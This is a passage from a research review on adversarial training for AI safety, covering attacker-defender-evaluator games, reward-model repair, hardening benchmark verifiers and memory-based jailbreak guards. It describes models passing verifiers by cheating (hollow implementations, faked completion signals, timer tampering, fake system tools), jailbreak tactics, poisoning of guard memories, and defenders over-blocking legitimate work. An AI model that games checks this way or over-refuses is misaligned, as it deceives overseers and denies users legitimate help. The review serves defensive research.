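The defender earns −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a reply that is both safe and helpful. A simple safe-or-unsafe verdict would give the last two the same reward. But the middle level makes the evaluator's accuracy more important. Suppose the defender tries to help, and its reply turns out unsafe with probability $p$ and safe and helpful otherwise. If the evaluator mistakes a share $m$ of unsafe replies for helpful ones, the average reward is

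$$1-2p(1-m)$$

compared with 0 for refusing. With a perfect evaluator, trying to help pays only if fewer than half of the replies are unsafe. If the evaluator misses half of the unsafe replies, trying to help pays even when nearly every reply is unsafe.

The evaluator's training labels come from outside the game. Several safety models vote on whether each reply is safe, and a second group of models then judges how useful it is, which separates plain refusals from helpful guidance. The evaluator learns to reproduce these labels, so its training objective doesn't depend on which player wins.

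#### What the three players learned

The largest attacker, with 14 billion parameters, raised its success rate against an ordinary Qwen3-8B from 21.8% to 67.8%, and against a DeepSeek model from 13% to 32%. GPT-5.2, which took no part in training, judged these attacks. After ten cycles, the success rate of attacks against the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench. The defender's scores on reasoning and coding tests hardly changed.

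The evaluators improved too, but from very different starting points:

| Size of evaluator | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | 97.0% | 98.2% |

The smaller evaluators were still wrong on more than a third of the test, yet attack success also fell against the defenders trained with them. The evaluators' errors may have partly cancelled out, or the test may have differed from the replies used in training. Tan and colleagues did not train the players with a frozen evaluator, so it is unclear how much the third role contributed.

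The test also cannot detect drift. Its 3,000 examples come from an ordinary Qwen3-8B that was told to answer each prompt in all three ways. The researchers kept only those where a second labelling method agreed with the intended label, so the examples are unusually clear, and none comes from a trained attacker or defender. An evaluator could improve on this test while becoming easier for the other two players to fool.

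### Repairing the model and its reward model together

Many developers train language models on scores from a reward model, which learns from human preferences how to rate replies. If the language model gives a harmful reply and the reward model scores it highly, further training makes such replies more likely. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for these joint failures.

Their attacker, the Safety Mentor, is an 8-billion-parameter model modified not to refuse. It builds each attack from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, such as a forensic expert who wants material for a courtroom demonstration. It also writes one harmful reply and one safe reply to its own prompt. The language model under test then answers the prompt, and a judging model scores the answer from 0 for safe to 5 for extremely harmful. The reward model meanwhile scores the prepared replies, so the system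 can find its blind spots even when the language model behaves well. The results determine what needs repair:

| | Reward model scores harm low | Reward model scores harm highly |
|---|---|---|
| Language model answers safely | No repair | Repair the reward model |
| Language model answers harmfully | Repair the language model | Repair both |

After an attack exposes a weakness, the system makes that attack's ingredients up to 40% more likely to appear again, with a cap so that no single ingredient dominates. The search stops at 4,000 failures. Liang and colleagues then train the reward model to prefer the safe replies before using it to train the language model. If they trained the language model first, it would learn from a reward model that still had the same blind spots. Both training stages also include general helpfulness data and examples of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

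They tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B, after ordinary training for helpfulness, with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. The share of safe replies rose from 75% to 95% on HarmBench and from 79% to 97% on StrongREJECT. Wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 7% to 10%. On a set of difficult safety comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. A second search found failures in 4.3% of attempts, compared with 63.5% in the first. The whole procedure took about 13 hours on eight A100 chips, including nine hours for the search.

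Repairing the reward model seems to matter. When Liang and colleagues trained only the language model, using 3,000 prompts and the original reward model, it reached 86% on HarmBench. The full method reached 91% with 2,000 examples, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

The judge is also more reliable than most. Three security researchers checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with all of the "safe" ones and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. A second model agreed with 98% of the "safe" verdicts and 97% of the "unsafe" ones. However, that sample came from the first search, when failures were common, and false alarms could make up a much larger share of the 4.3% failure rate in the second. Liang and colleagues also don't use the judge in the repair stage. The reward there comes from the repaired reward model, so the language model never trains directly on the judge's verdicts. But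 the same judge helped select the failures and scored the final model's safety, so any blind spot it has would affect both.

### Keeping a trained evaluator honest

A trained evaluator is unnecessary when a program can determine whether an attack succeeded, for example by checking whether a model revealed a PIN. For harmful text, a trained evaluator becomes worthwhile as the true success rate approaches the judge's false positive rate. A fixed judge is adequate while 40% of attacks succeed, but at 2%, most of the attacks it rewards have failed. Small improvements in accuracy then matter, because they can remove a large share of the errors. TriPlay-RL's largest evaluator gained only 1.2 points of accuracy, but this removed 40% of its errors. If false positives fell by the same proportion in the worked example, the 29 false successes would drop to about 18, slightly fewer than the real ones.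 The evaluator took up a sixth of the training steps, and its examples also had to be labelled.

Outside labels keep the evaluator from confirming its own mistakes, but the models that supply them have blind spots too. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow as the cycle repeats. Adding more models to the vote does not fully solve the problem, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that for some kinds of requests, judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

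Human labels are a better reference standard, and a game needs fairly few of them if people mostly label the attacks that the evaluator flags. In the worked example, they would find that 20 of 49 flagged attacks were real. Multiplying the reported rate of 4.9% by that share gives the true rate of 2%. If the share falls between rounds by more than the improving defence would explain, the attacker is probably learning to fool the evaluator. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* uses a similar alarm in training, triggered when the share of wrong but accepted answers is at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive checks. That threshold would be too coarse for a game where only 2% of attacks succeed. People also need to label some unflagged replies to catch a defender that has learned to hide harmful content from the evaluator.

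A developer can also accept more missed attacks in exchange for fewer false successes. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes a judge of this kind, which replaces one open-ended verdict with several simpler tasks. If such a judge caught 14 of the 20 real successes and flagged 0.5% of harmless replies, it would record about 5 false successes, and nearly three-quarters of the attacker's rewards would be for real successes. The paper warns that an attacker trained against this judge might learn to exploit it too.

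*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a game in which the judge, a reward model, is the target. One model, the hacker, searches for replies that the reward model overrates, while another, the auditor, learns to recognise them. The hacker loses reward when the auditor rates a reply as suspicious, so it has to find less obvious errors. This can reveal loopholes before the players in the main game find them, but the auditor needs reliable examples of good replies, or it will learn the reward model's mistakes.

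## What stops the defender from blocking legitimate use?

A defender can win by making the target useless. A crashed server, a chatbot that refuses every request and a benchmark verifier that fails every submission all have an attack success rate of zero. Someone therefore has to keep using the target for its proper purpose during the game. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from experiments on benchmark verifiers, because Zhong and colleagues gave this job to a separate agent, the solver, in one experiment and left the solver out of another for efficiency.

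### How often verifiers accept cheating

Zhong and colleagues first measured how many verifiers need hardening. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents, and told them to pass the verifier without doing the work. The models, which could not read the verifier's code, passed in 4,848 runs, and a judging model classed 75% of these as cheating. The cheating runs came from 323 tasks (16% of the total). The researchers checked the first 49 of those tasks by hand and found no false positives.

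Many of the cheats were simple. One task was to write a script that reads diagnostic data from disks and reports which ones are failing. The agent's script ignored the data and used the file names, which contained words like "failing". *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) classes 2,243 of the 3,632 cheating runs as hollow implementations, which pass the tests but contain no real logic.

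The figure of 323 hackable tasks is uncertain. The five collections overlap. Bercovich and colleagues count 1,860 distinct tasks and confirmed that 331 of them were hackable. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports the same number of cheating runs but counts 409 hackable tasks, or 22%. The entire increase from 323 to 409 is in the Terminal Bench family of benchmarks, where the count rose from 85 to 171. None of these counts of hackable tasks measures how often agents cheat unprompted.

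### Attack, patch and validation

The loop that Zhong and colleagues built starts with a precheck. The solver attempts each unmodified task up to four times, and the loop excludes any task it never solves. This left 77 of 100 Terminal Bench tasks. Without the precheck, a failure after a patch would be weak evidence that the patch blocked legitimate solutions, since the solver might never have been able to do the task.

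But the precheck does not show that the original verifier is fair. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points. Some tasks were therefore rejecting correct solutions before anyone hardened them, and a solver that happened to use an accepted approach would not have exposed the problem.

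In the attack phase, the attacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. On KernelBench, where the reward is the measured speed-up, the loop checks for a reported speed-up of at least 10x. If three attempts fail, the loop marks the task as robust against this attacker and stops.

After a successful attack, the defender edits a copy of the verifier. The defender may change the test scripts and the files that build the task's environment, but not the task's instructions or the reference solution, so it cannot fix a flaw by changing the task's requirements. It may also decide that the supposed attack was an honest solution. The loop ends after three such decisions in a row.

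The solver then attempts the patched task once. If the solver fails, the loop discards the patch but keeps the attack, so the next iteration skips the attack phase and the defender tries again. Each retry counts as one of the loop's ten iterations, so if the defender keeps blocking too much, the loop ends with the verifier still exploitable rather than with a patch that blocks honest agents.

### A reference solution in place of the solver

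To save effort on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues checked patches against each task's reference solution instead of a solver agent. The experiment therefore also tested, unintentionally, what the agent contributes.

The researchers hardened the benchmark's 100 simplest tasks together and examined the result on one, square matrix multiplication. All these tasks use the same checking code, so one task's verifier can represent the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 133 attacks from descriptions of published exploits, 49 attacks without those hints, and 49 honest solutions. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a similar set. The researchers then scored the same submissions with successive versions of the verifier.

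| Version of the verifier | Gemini's attacks, with hints | Gemini's attacks, no hints | Gemini's honest solutions accepted | Claude's honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% | 90% |
| Iteration 5, raw | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 5, relaxed later | 41% | 61% | 98% | 92% |
| Iteration 8, raw | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 11, raw | 0% | 0% | 94% | 22% |
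| Iteration 13 (final), raw | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 13 (final), relaxed later | 0% | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The raw final verifier stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution. Two defences caused these rejections. One disabled a part of Python that attackers had used to examine the verifier while it ran. PyTorch's `load_inline` function, the standard way to submit custom code for a graphics chip, uses the same part to find the file it should compile. The task's instructions show this function in use, but the reference solution never calls it, so the reference kept passing while ordinary submissions failed.

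The other defence ran each timed trial in a new thread to stop cheats that move work into the background. This broke solutions that set up their own link to a matrix library in one trial and reused it in the next. Claude tended to write such solutions, while Gemini usually used PyTorch, which manages the link itself.

That difference explains the odd result at iteration 11. In that round the defender was importing fixes made for other tasks and happened to test them with a submission that used `load_inline`. The submission failed, so the defender narrowed the first defence. Most of Gemini's solutions passed again, but the second defence still blocked most of Claude's. Later imports replaced the narrowed defence with the broad version. The reference solution passed both versions, so testing with it couldn't show that the narrower one was better.

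After the run, the researchers showed the defender the verifier and one honest solution that it had wrongly rejected, and asked for the smallest change that would let the solution through. The defender relaxed both defences, and the final verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's while still stopping every attack. One counterexample was enough, which suggests that the defender had lacked information rather than skill. But people had to notice the fault first, and the recovery was measured only on solutions written by these two models, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of solution.

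An attack success rate can be misleading on its own, as the two versions of iteration 5 show. The raw version appeared to have almost solved the problem, but most of its apparent strength came from checks that also blocked honest work. Once relaxed, it let through 41% of Gemini's hinted attacks and 61% of the others. By iteration 8, the remaining defences alone could stop every attack. A developer who tracked only attacks would have seen little difference between the two stages. Even though the raw version at iteration 5 rejected all honest work, it still let through 15% of Claude's hinted attacks.

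Zhong and colleagues did not repeat the run with a solver agent. The follow-up hardened 53 KernelBench tasks with a solver and other safeguards. Honest solutions from three models then passed 90.6% to 98.1% of the time, within two points of their rates before the repairs. The follow-up used different models and a different starting verifier, so it is supporting evidence rather than a controlled comparison.

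Developers still check patches against reference solutions. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, attacked its own verifiers and added a check after each successful attack. It tested each new check against the attack and the reference solutions. This procedure can likewise miss a check that rejects an honest solution, if that solution uses something the references do not.

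### Why one accepted solution does not protect the others

A solver agent helps, but it did not fully prevent hardening from blocking legitimate solutions on Terminal Bench, where Gemini 3 Flash attempted the task after every patch. The share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed still fell from 76.1% to 65.2% after hardening. The number of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts fell from 65 to 57 of 77, although chance could explain the difference in that smaller comparison. Cheating by the solver does not explain the drop, which was about the same after a judging model removed suspicious solutions.

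One of these tasks was to debug a logistic-regression program. Attackers had faked the signal that training was complete, so the defender added tests that compared the program's gradients with reference gradients. The tests rejected the fakes, but also rejected solutions from solvers that had added regularisation, a common technique that changes the function being minimised. Any solver that did not change that function would have approved the patch.

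A functional test that tries only one input can miss a repair that blocks legitimate use. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a web program whose repairs blocked an attack by rejecting every header value (a short field sent with a web request) that contained a space. The functional test tried only "en-US", which has no space, so it did not detect that the repairs also rejected valid values such as "gzip, deflate".

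To see how much one attempt can reveal, suppose that a patch blocks a share $b$ of the legitimate solutions that people or agents would write. A solver that picks its solution at random from the same range, and never fails for other reasons, misses the damage with probability $1-b$. With $n$ independent attempts, the probability that all of them miss it is

$$(1-b)^n$$

A patch that blocks 10% of solutions has a 90% chance of passing a single attempt, and detecting it with 95% probability takes 29 attempts. Small losses also add up. If each of eight patches blocks 2% of the solutions that remain, each has a 98% chance of approval, but together they block 15%. On Terminal Bench, the pass rate fell from 76.1% to 65.2%, a loss of 14% of the original passes, which could have happened without any single bad patch.

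The formula assumes that attempts vary. A reference solution is the same every time, so running it 29 times reveals no more than running it once. An agent's attempts vary only partly, because a model tends to favor certain approaches, as Claude and Gemini did on KernelBench. Using solvers from several developers would probably reveal more than running one solver repeatedly.

More attempts also make it more likely that a solver will fail at least once for reasons unrelated to the patch. A solver that fails one time in ten would pass 29 attempts in a row only about 5% of the time, even if the patch did no harm. Requiring every attempt to pass would therefore reject nearly all good patches.

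The follow-up avoids this problem by collecting successful solver runs before hardening and checking that they are honest. Every patch must then accept all of these runs. Since each run has passed before, a failure suggests that the patch is at fault. A reviewing model also checks whether the patch changed what counts as completing the task, and a fresh solver still attempts it. The researchers removed these safeguards in turn on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the honest solutions.

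| Safeguards in the loop | Honest attempts accepted after hardening |
|---|---|
| All three | 91.2% |
| No replay of stored solutions | 87.6% |
| No fresh solver | 91.5% |
| No reviewing model | 93.5% |
| None | 71.2% |

The original verifiers accepted 93.1%. Safeguards therefore prevented most of the damage, but removing the fresh solver alone made no measurable difference. Solvers are still needed, because most of the stored solutions came from earlier solver runs. The result suggests that a developer can do much of the solver's work once and reuse it.

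Stored solutions still don't cover every legitimate approach. In one task, the agent had to write a command-line program that classifies images. A patch narrowed the list of files that pass from the agent's workspace to the verifier, and all 11 stored solutions still worked. A fresh solver then wrote a program that relied on a helper file missing from the list. The loop rejected the patch, and the defender put the file back on the list while keeping its new checks against cheating. Even if the 11 solutions had been a random sample, a patch that passed all of them could still block up to 24% of legitimate solutions, at 95% confidence.

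Even with all three safeguards, honest acceptance fell by 4 to 8 points on 155 tasks from SETA, depending on the model. The fresh solver raised the estimated cost of model use on Terminal Bench modestly, from $0.80 to $1.45 per task.

### Is a precise attacker enough?

Huang and colleagues instead credit the attacker's precise reports for the absence of destructive patches in RvB's pharmacy experiment, and they call the attacker a "stringent semantic verifier".

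But Huang and colleagues also test the running service after each patch in one experiment, and try harmless prompts on each new set of filter rules in the other. These checks do part of a solver's work, and the researchers did not run either game without them. The checks are also fairly shallow. The pharmacy experiment counts a server error or a missing interface as a disruption, so a patch that kept every page loading but rejected every valid order would probably pass.

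*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, is an outside test of the claim. It gave 11 agents 213 vulnerabilities to repair in C and C++ programs, along with the input that triggered each crash and the crash report. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original attack in 97.2% of tasks. Only 70.9% of its patches gave the same results as a hand-checked repair on harmless inputs and passed the project's own tests. The share fell to 59.2% when patches also had to stop variants of the attack.

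A precise account of an attack is therefore not enough. The comparison with RvB is inexact because PatchBench selects flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes, while RvB's attacker names the faulty lines. Some of the failures are also not over-blocking, such as when a patched program still gives a wrong answer that the hand-checked repair corrects. Even so, a better diagnosis only helps the defender write a good patch and does not help check whether the patch works as intended.

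*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) gives an example of a bad patch that ordinary checks accept. OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, converted a name into a number and used that number as a position in a table without checking that the table was long enough. A correct patch rejects numbers that are too large. The faulty one misread the conversion's success code as a failure, so it rejected every valid name. The program still built and the crash disappeared. The project's tests also passed, because none of them checked whether a valid name still worked.

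#### Do models tend to break things?

*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) provides some evidence against the worry that defenders will block legitimate use. It studied security patches written by language models, which scored an average of 0.832 out of 1 for preserving functions and 0.251 for removing the vulnerability. There was no significant trade-off between the two scores. Models seem much more likely to leave a vulnerability in place than to break the program.

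A game discards patches that fail to stop the attack, including those that change nothing important and so preserve every function. This raises the share of destructive patches among those that remain. Suppose that, of 100 candidate patches, 25 repair the flaw properly, 10 are destructive because they disable the feature that contains it, and 65 have no effect. Replaying the attack removes the 65 ineffective patches, so the destructive share rises from 10% to 29% (10 of 35). A stricter attacker can raise it further if it defeats a larger proportion of the careful repairs than of the destructive patches.

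### When a separate solver is needed

The same selection effect gives a rough rule for when the existing checks are inadequate. Suppose that a broad repair, such as disabling a feature, always stops the attack, while a precise repair stops it with probability $q$ and harms nothing. Let $c$ be the probability that the existing checks catch the broad repair. If the defender tries both kinds equally often, the game accepts more broad repairs than precise ones when

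$$1-c>q$$

If precise repairs work 60% of the time, the existing checks must catch more than 40% of the broad ones just to make precise repairs more common. On KernelBench, the reference solution could not detect the loss of `load_inline`, so $c$, the fraction of broad repairs caught, was zero for that defence.

A separate solver is worth adding when the defender can easily over-block, legitimate uses vary, and the existing tests miss some of those uses. All three conditions hold for benchmark verifiers. An extra check takes a few lines of code, agents can solve the same task in many ways, and the defender is editing the tests themselves. Often the only independent evidence of legitimate use is a single reference solution.

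If legitimate use takes only a few known forms, ordinary tests can cover them and the solver adds little. For many software patches, the old program can also be used to check the new one, because it already handles most harmless inputs correctly. Sarker and Lahiri used a language model to help write harmless inputs, ran the old and patched programs on them, and compared the programs' behaviour. They tested this on 134 correct patches and 251 faulty ones made by altering correct patches. Checking only for crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the faulty patches, while comparing behaviour caught 64%.

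The comparison also flagged 18% of the correct patches, because a good repair sometimes changes harmless behaviour intentionally. One correct OpenSC fix returned an error where the old program had ignored a failure and continued. A person or another model has to decide whether such a change is acceptable. Even if the original and patched programs agree on every tested input, they may behave differently on others.

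For content filters, the corresponding test is a harmless request that resembles an attack. Ordinary questions are less useful because even a filter that blocks far too much may let them through. The disguised harmless prompts that Qi and colleagues used to train their guard model therefore serve much the same purpose as a solver for a benchmark.

A solver cannot help when honest work and cheating leave the same traces. Zhong and colleagues describe a Terminal Bench task that requires an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. The verifier runs in a container without access to the underlying disk, so it cannot distinguish secure deletion from ordinary deletion. Any check of the final state that rejects ordinary deletion also rejects the honest solution, and the only remedy is to redesign the task's environment.

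## When does it help to share defences between targets?

Hardening one target at a time often means finding the same flaw repeatedly. All KernelBench tasks use the same timing code, so an agent that can tamper with the clock on one task can do it on all of them, and 100 defenders working separately would each have to write the same repair. Zhong and colleagues therefore added a shared defence pool to their loop, so that each task's defender can use fixes written for other tasks. Some guards for chatbots and agents keep a comparable store of past attacks. Sharing can protect a target from attacks it has never faced, but it can also spread faulty fixes.

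### How fixes enter and leave the pool

The pool is a git repository, which lets programmers combine their edits and keep earlier versions. It starts as a copy of one task's verifier. Defenders may add only general fixes, such as protection against tampering with the clock or file permissions. Anything specific to one task stays in that task's verifier, and a defender who is in doubt should leave the pool unchanged.

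When the pool has new fixes, the loop skips the attack and prompts the task's defender to merge them into its own verifier. These import rounds do not count towards the limit of ten iterations. A barrier holds every task at the end of a round until all the others finish, so they all use the same version of the pool. Without it, a fast task could add several fixes while a slow one was still on its first.

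A cap also prevents a task from importing fixes twice in a row without facing a new attack. Otherwise a task could keep importing other tasks' fixes indefinitely, and its own attacker would never look for flaws that the others had missed.

An imported fix, like a local one, must still allow a solver or reference solution to succeed. It is less clear whether a fix must pass this test before it enters the shared pool. In the published pseudocode, a defender can contribute a fix while still drafting the patch, before the solver has tested it, but in the description of the barrier, validation comes first.

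### What the pool added on KernelBench

Over 14 iterations on KernelBench, the pool received 171 contributions from 45 tasks. The final verifier for task 001, square matrix multiplication, kept code from 15 of these contributions, which were written for 13 other tasks. None of its code came from task 001's own defender. Code from some tasks protected the timer, code from others ran the reference and the submission in separate processes, and code from another made the random inputs unpredictable.

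This record shows that fixes moved between tasks, but not that task 001 needed them, since its own defender might have written equivalent ones. A better test is to run the loop with and without the pool. Zhong and colleagues did this both when the loop's attacker could read the verifier's code and when it could not. Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the hardened verifiers without seeing their code, using either published exploits or its own ideas.

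| Loop used for hardening | KernelBench: known exploits | KernelBench: own ideas | Terminal Bench: known exploits | Terminal Bench: own ideas | Terminal Bench: honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 62% | 76% | 51.6% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
| Neither pool nor access | 52% | 20% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Pool only | 6% | 0% | 56.2% | 22.3% | 77.0% |
| Access only | 2% | 0% | 45.9% | 24.0% | 72.6% |
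| Pool and access | 0% | 0% | 39.5% | 16.9% | 64.8% |

(The Terminal Bench figures before hardening combine three runs, so they differ slightly from those of the main run alone.)

When the loop's attacker could not read the verifier, the pool made a very large difference on KernelBench, including against Claude Opus 4.7's attacks. Without the pool, hardening left that model's success rates unchanged at 44% for known exploits and 61% for its own ideas. With the pool, they fell to 2% and 6%. When the loop's attacker could read the verifier, adding the pool made little further difference. The drop from 2% to 0% is two or three attacks out of 133, which could easily be due to chance.

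Part of the pool's benefit comes from a wider search. Suppose each task's attacker has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. If 100 tasks work separately, about 95 of them will still have the flaw. If they share their fixes, the flaw remains only if all 100 attackers miss it, which has a probability of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. But since KernelBench's tasks all use the same checking code, a developer might get much the same benefit by running 100 attackers against one task. Zhong and colleagues did not compare the pool with a single-task loop that had an equal number of attacks, so the experiment does not separate the effect of sharing from that of extra searching.

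### Why it helped less on Terminal Bench

Terminal Bench tasks share some standard test scripts, but each also has its own checks. A general fix can protect the shared scripts but not flaws in a task's own checks. When the loop's attacker had access, adding the pool of shared defences lowered the success rate of known exploits by 6.4 percentage points and of Gemini's own ideas by 7.1. It also lowered the acceptance rate for honest attempts by 7.8 points, about as much as it lowered the success of exploits. Chance could account for some of these differences, especially since repeated attempts on one task tend to succeed or fail together.

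The pool alone seems to have made known exploits slightly more successful. Their success rate rose from 42.9% to 50.7%, excluding attempts that a judging model found had solved the task honestly. Many of these exploits replace a standard system tool with a fake. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an attacker without access never discovered this method, so no defender guarded against it, and that the fixes added more shell commands that fake tools could intercept. If so, sharing the fixes also gave many tasks a new weakness.

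#### A correction that did not last

Sharing through a pool can also replace a better fix with a worse one. In KernelBench's main run, one defender corrected an over-strict fix, but later imports overwrote the correction with the broad version. That version came from tasks whose defenders had not tried it on an ordinary submission. Defenders had instructions not to overwrite a better fix, but they could not tell from the code that the narrow version was better, and the failed submission that had led to the correction was not shared with it.

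A shared pool spreads harmful fixes as well as good ones. If each of 100 defenders has a 1% chance of writing a harmful fix that passes its own test, separate loops would damage about one task on average. If every task instead imports every fix from the pool, there is a 63% chance that at least one harmful fix reaches all 100 tasks.

### Memories of past attacks

Content filters and agents can share descriptions of attacks and how to respond to them, even if they have no common test script to repair. EvoDefense closes its library after training, but two newer systems consult theirs while handling requests.

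*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard whose memory pairs each reason to block a request with a reason to allow a similar one. Each entry records the attacker's strategy, the action requested and the intended harm. For example, the guard might use an entry to block a request that uses a research project as a pretext for getting operational details about weapons, but to allow a request to brainstorm safety protocols. The strategy comes from a fixed list of eight, such as persuasion or role play, plus an open category, so one entry can apply to many topics.

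The guard learns from a harmful request paired with a harmless counterpart. One model decides whether to create, revise or delete a memory entry, or change nothing, and another writes the text. Ordinary code rejects malformed entries and near-duplicates, and limits the memory to 200 entries.

To find relevant entries, the system converts the request and each entry into lists of numbers and compares their directions. If $\theta$ is the angle between two lists, the similarity is

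$$s=\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}$$

Identical directions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.5. A second model reads the 15 highest-scoring entries and discards those that do not apply. The guard then receives up to five of the remaining entries before it decides.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) presents SED, a defence with no separate guard. After an agent finishes a task, a judging model reads the full record. If the agent caused harm, SED saves the episode and writes up to three policies. Each policy describes when it applies, which signs to look for and how to respond. SED arranges the policies in a tree, with general rules above specific ones.

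For a new request, SED selects the three most similar policies, taking at most two from the same branch. It adds these policies and the general rules directly above them to the agent's own instructions.

Both systems benefit from turning cases into rules. The adaptive attack AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 98.0% of the time against an undefended DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent. Recalling past episodes cut this to 42.3%, writing policies from those episodes cut it to 28.1%, and arranging the policies in a tree cut it to 17.8%. In Membrane's tests, stored examples also helped much less than structured entries. These results support the KernelBench rule of sharing general fixes, because a description of what made an attack work is more useful than a record of that attack.

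### How far does a lesson carry?

Choi and colleagues score Membrane by the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests it blocks and the share of harmless ones it accepts. They call this F1, although it differs from the F1 used for Lattice. To test transfer, they filled the memory from one kind of attack and tested it on another. On HarmBench, the score was 80.8%, compared with 92.8% when both attacks were the same. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, it was 69.5%, compared with 79.0%.

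Choi and colleagues describe this as retaining 87% and 88% of the performance, but in their other tests the guard scored about 60.5% on HarmBench and 71.5% on AgentHarm with an empty memory. Compared with those scores, memory from a different attack provided about 63% of the gain that memory from the same attack did on HarmBench, and no visible gain on AgentHarm. The comparison is rough because the averages cover slightly different sets of attacks, but it suggests that the memory transfers much less well than the 87% and 88% figures imply.

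The guard does better if it can keep learning. In another test, Choi and colleagues filled its memory from five kinds of attack and then sent the guard a stream of a sixth kind. The score clearly improved in 11 of 12 streams. In the largest improvement, the success rate of persuasion attacks on AgentHarm fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. The benchmark supplied a harmless counterpart for every attack, which a deployed guard would have to find or write for itself. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) argues that memory-based guards generalise weakly to variants and can't store an attack until they have encountered it, which fits Membrane's results on AgentHarm.

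SED's results cover eight benchmarks, but Le and colleagues start each one with an empty memory. The results therefore show that the learning procedure works in many settings, but they don't show that a policy learned in one setting protects another. Within a single stream of adaptive attacks, a memory frozen after 100 harmful goals still helped against later ones. Cumulative attack success was 23.4% without a defence, 13.4% with the frozen memory and 9.4% when SED kept learning.

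#### Moving a defence to another model

Neither experiment moved a memory from one model to another. Choi and colleagues did apply their method to other models, and the system refused 7 to 14% of harmless AgentHarm tasks with Qwen3-8B but 35 to 48% with Qwen3-32B.

Other work suggests that defences may partly transfer. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), guards tuned for one model still reduced attacks on others without further tuning, but both the security they provided and the agent's usefulness depended on the receiving model. Similar behaviour may predict transfer better than a shared developer does. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reports that a defence worked better when it came from the model that behaved most like the target than when it came from another model by the same provider. That defence was a single example of an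 attack and a refusal, placed before each prompt, so a larger memory might behave differently.

A fix placed outside the model may be easier to share between targets. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes seven patches, one for each recurring type of flaw. One of them, for example, checks that the user has authorised a privileged action. Across several models and two agent programs, the patches lowered attack success by an average of 36 percentage points. They worked less well against fictional framing and false claims of trust, whose success rates remained about 33 points above those of the other five types. Both depend heavily on how a model interprets text, which may explain why a check at the tool boundary was less effective against them.

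### How a bad entry spreads

A memory can become too strict even if nobody attacks the memory itself. In tests of a rule-based guard, *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% after the guard had learned from four families of attack. On AgentHarm, SED's policies raised refusals of harmless tasks from 0% to 5.1%. When SED also learned during the harmless tasks, its judge sometimes mistook a legitimate step for a harmful one, and the resulting policy blocked related tasks.

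An attacker can deliberately make a guard refuse more harmless requests. Choi and colleagues added false entries to Membrane's memory at rates of 10% and 20%. An attacker who could only influence what the system learned did limited damage, but one who wrote entries directly into the memory raised refusals of harmless requests from 10.8% to 32.1% at the 20% rate. The false entries hardly helped jailbreaks, which succeeded at most 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% with a clean memory. This may be because the guard treats entries as advice rather than orders. The researchers did not test an attacker who also knew the guard's instructions.

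The remedy multiplies the similarity score of unvetted entries by 0.1, which brought refusals back to roughly the clean level. This works because an unvetted entry can then score at most 0.1, while a vetted entry that has nothing to do with the request scores about 0.5. The remedy effectively quarantines unvetted entries, so a useful new defence would stay quarantined until someone approved it.

An attacker can also exploit SED's reliance on failures. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes injections that lead SED to learn policies that then block legitimate requests. Two remedies reduced these refusals but did not eliminate them, and some persisted even when the learned policy had the right scope. The attack works only if the agent follows the initial injection, and the current DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models resisted the injections in the study. The main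 experiments covered only one capability in one workplace application.

In these tests, the damage stayed with the system that held the memory. If several systems imported the same entry, an attacker could affect them all by fooling only one contributor. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) demonstrates a related kind of spread, in which agents pick up an attacker's goal from shared files and memory. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the goal at a rate of 69%, and two other models at 94 to 100%. Those files were ordinary working documents rather than defences, but an agent would have even more reason to trust a file presented as security rules.

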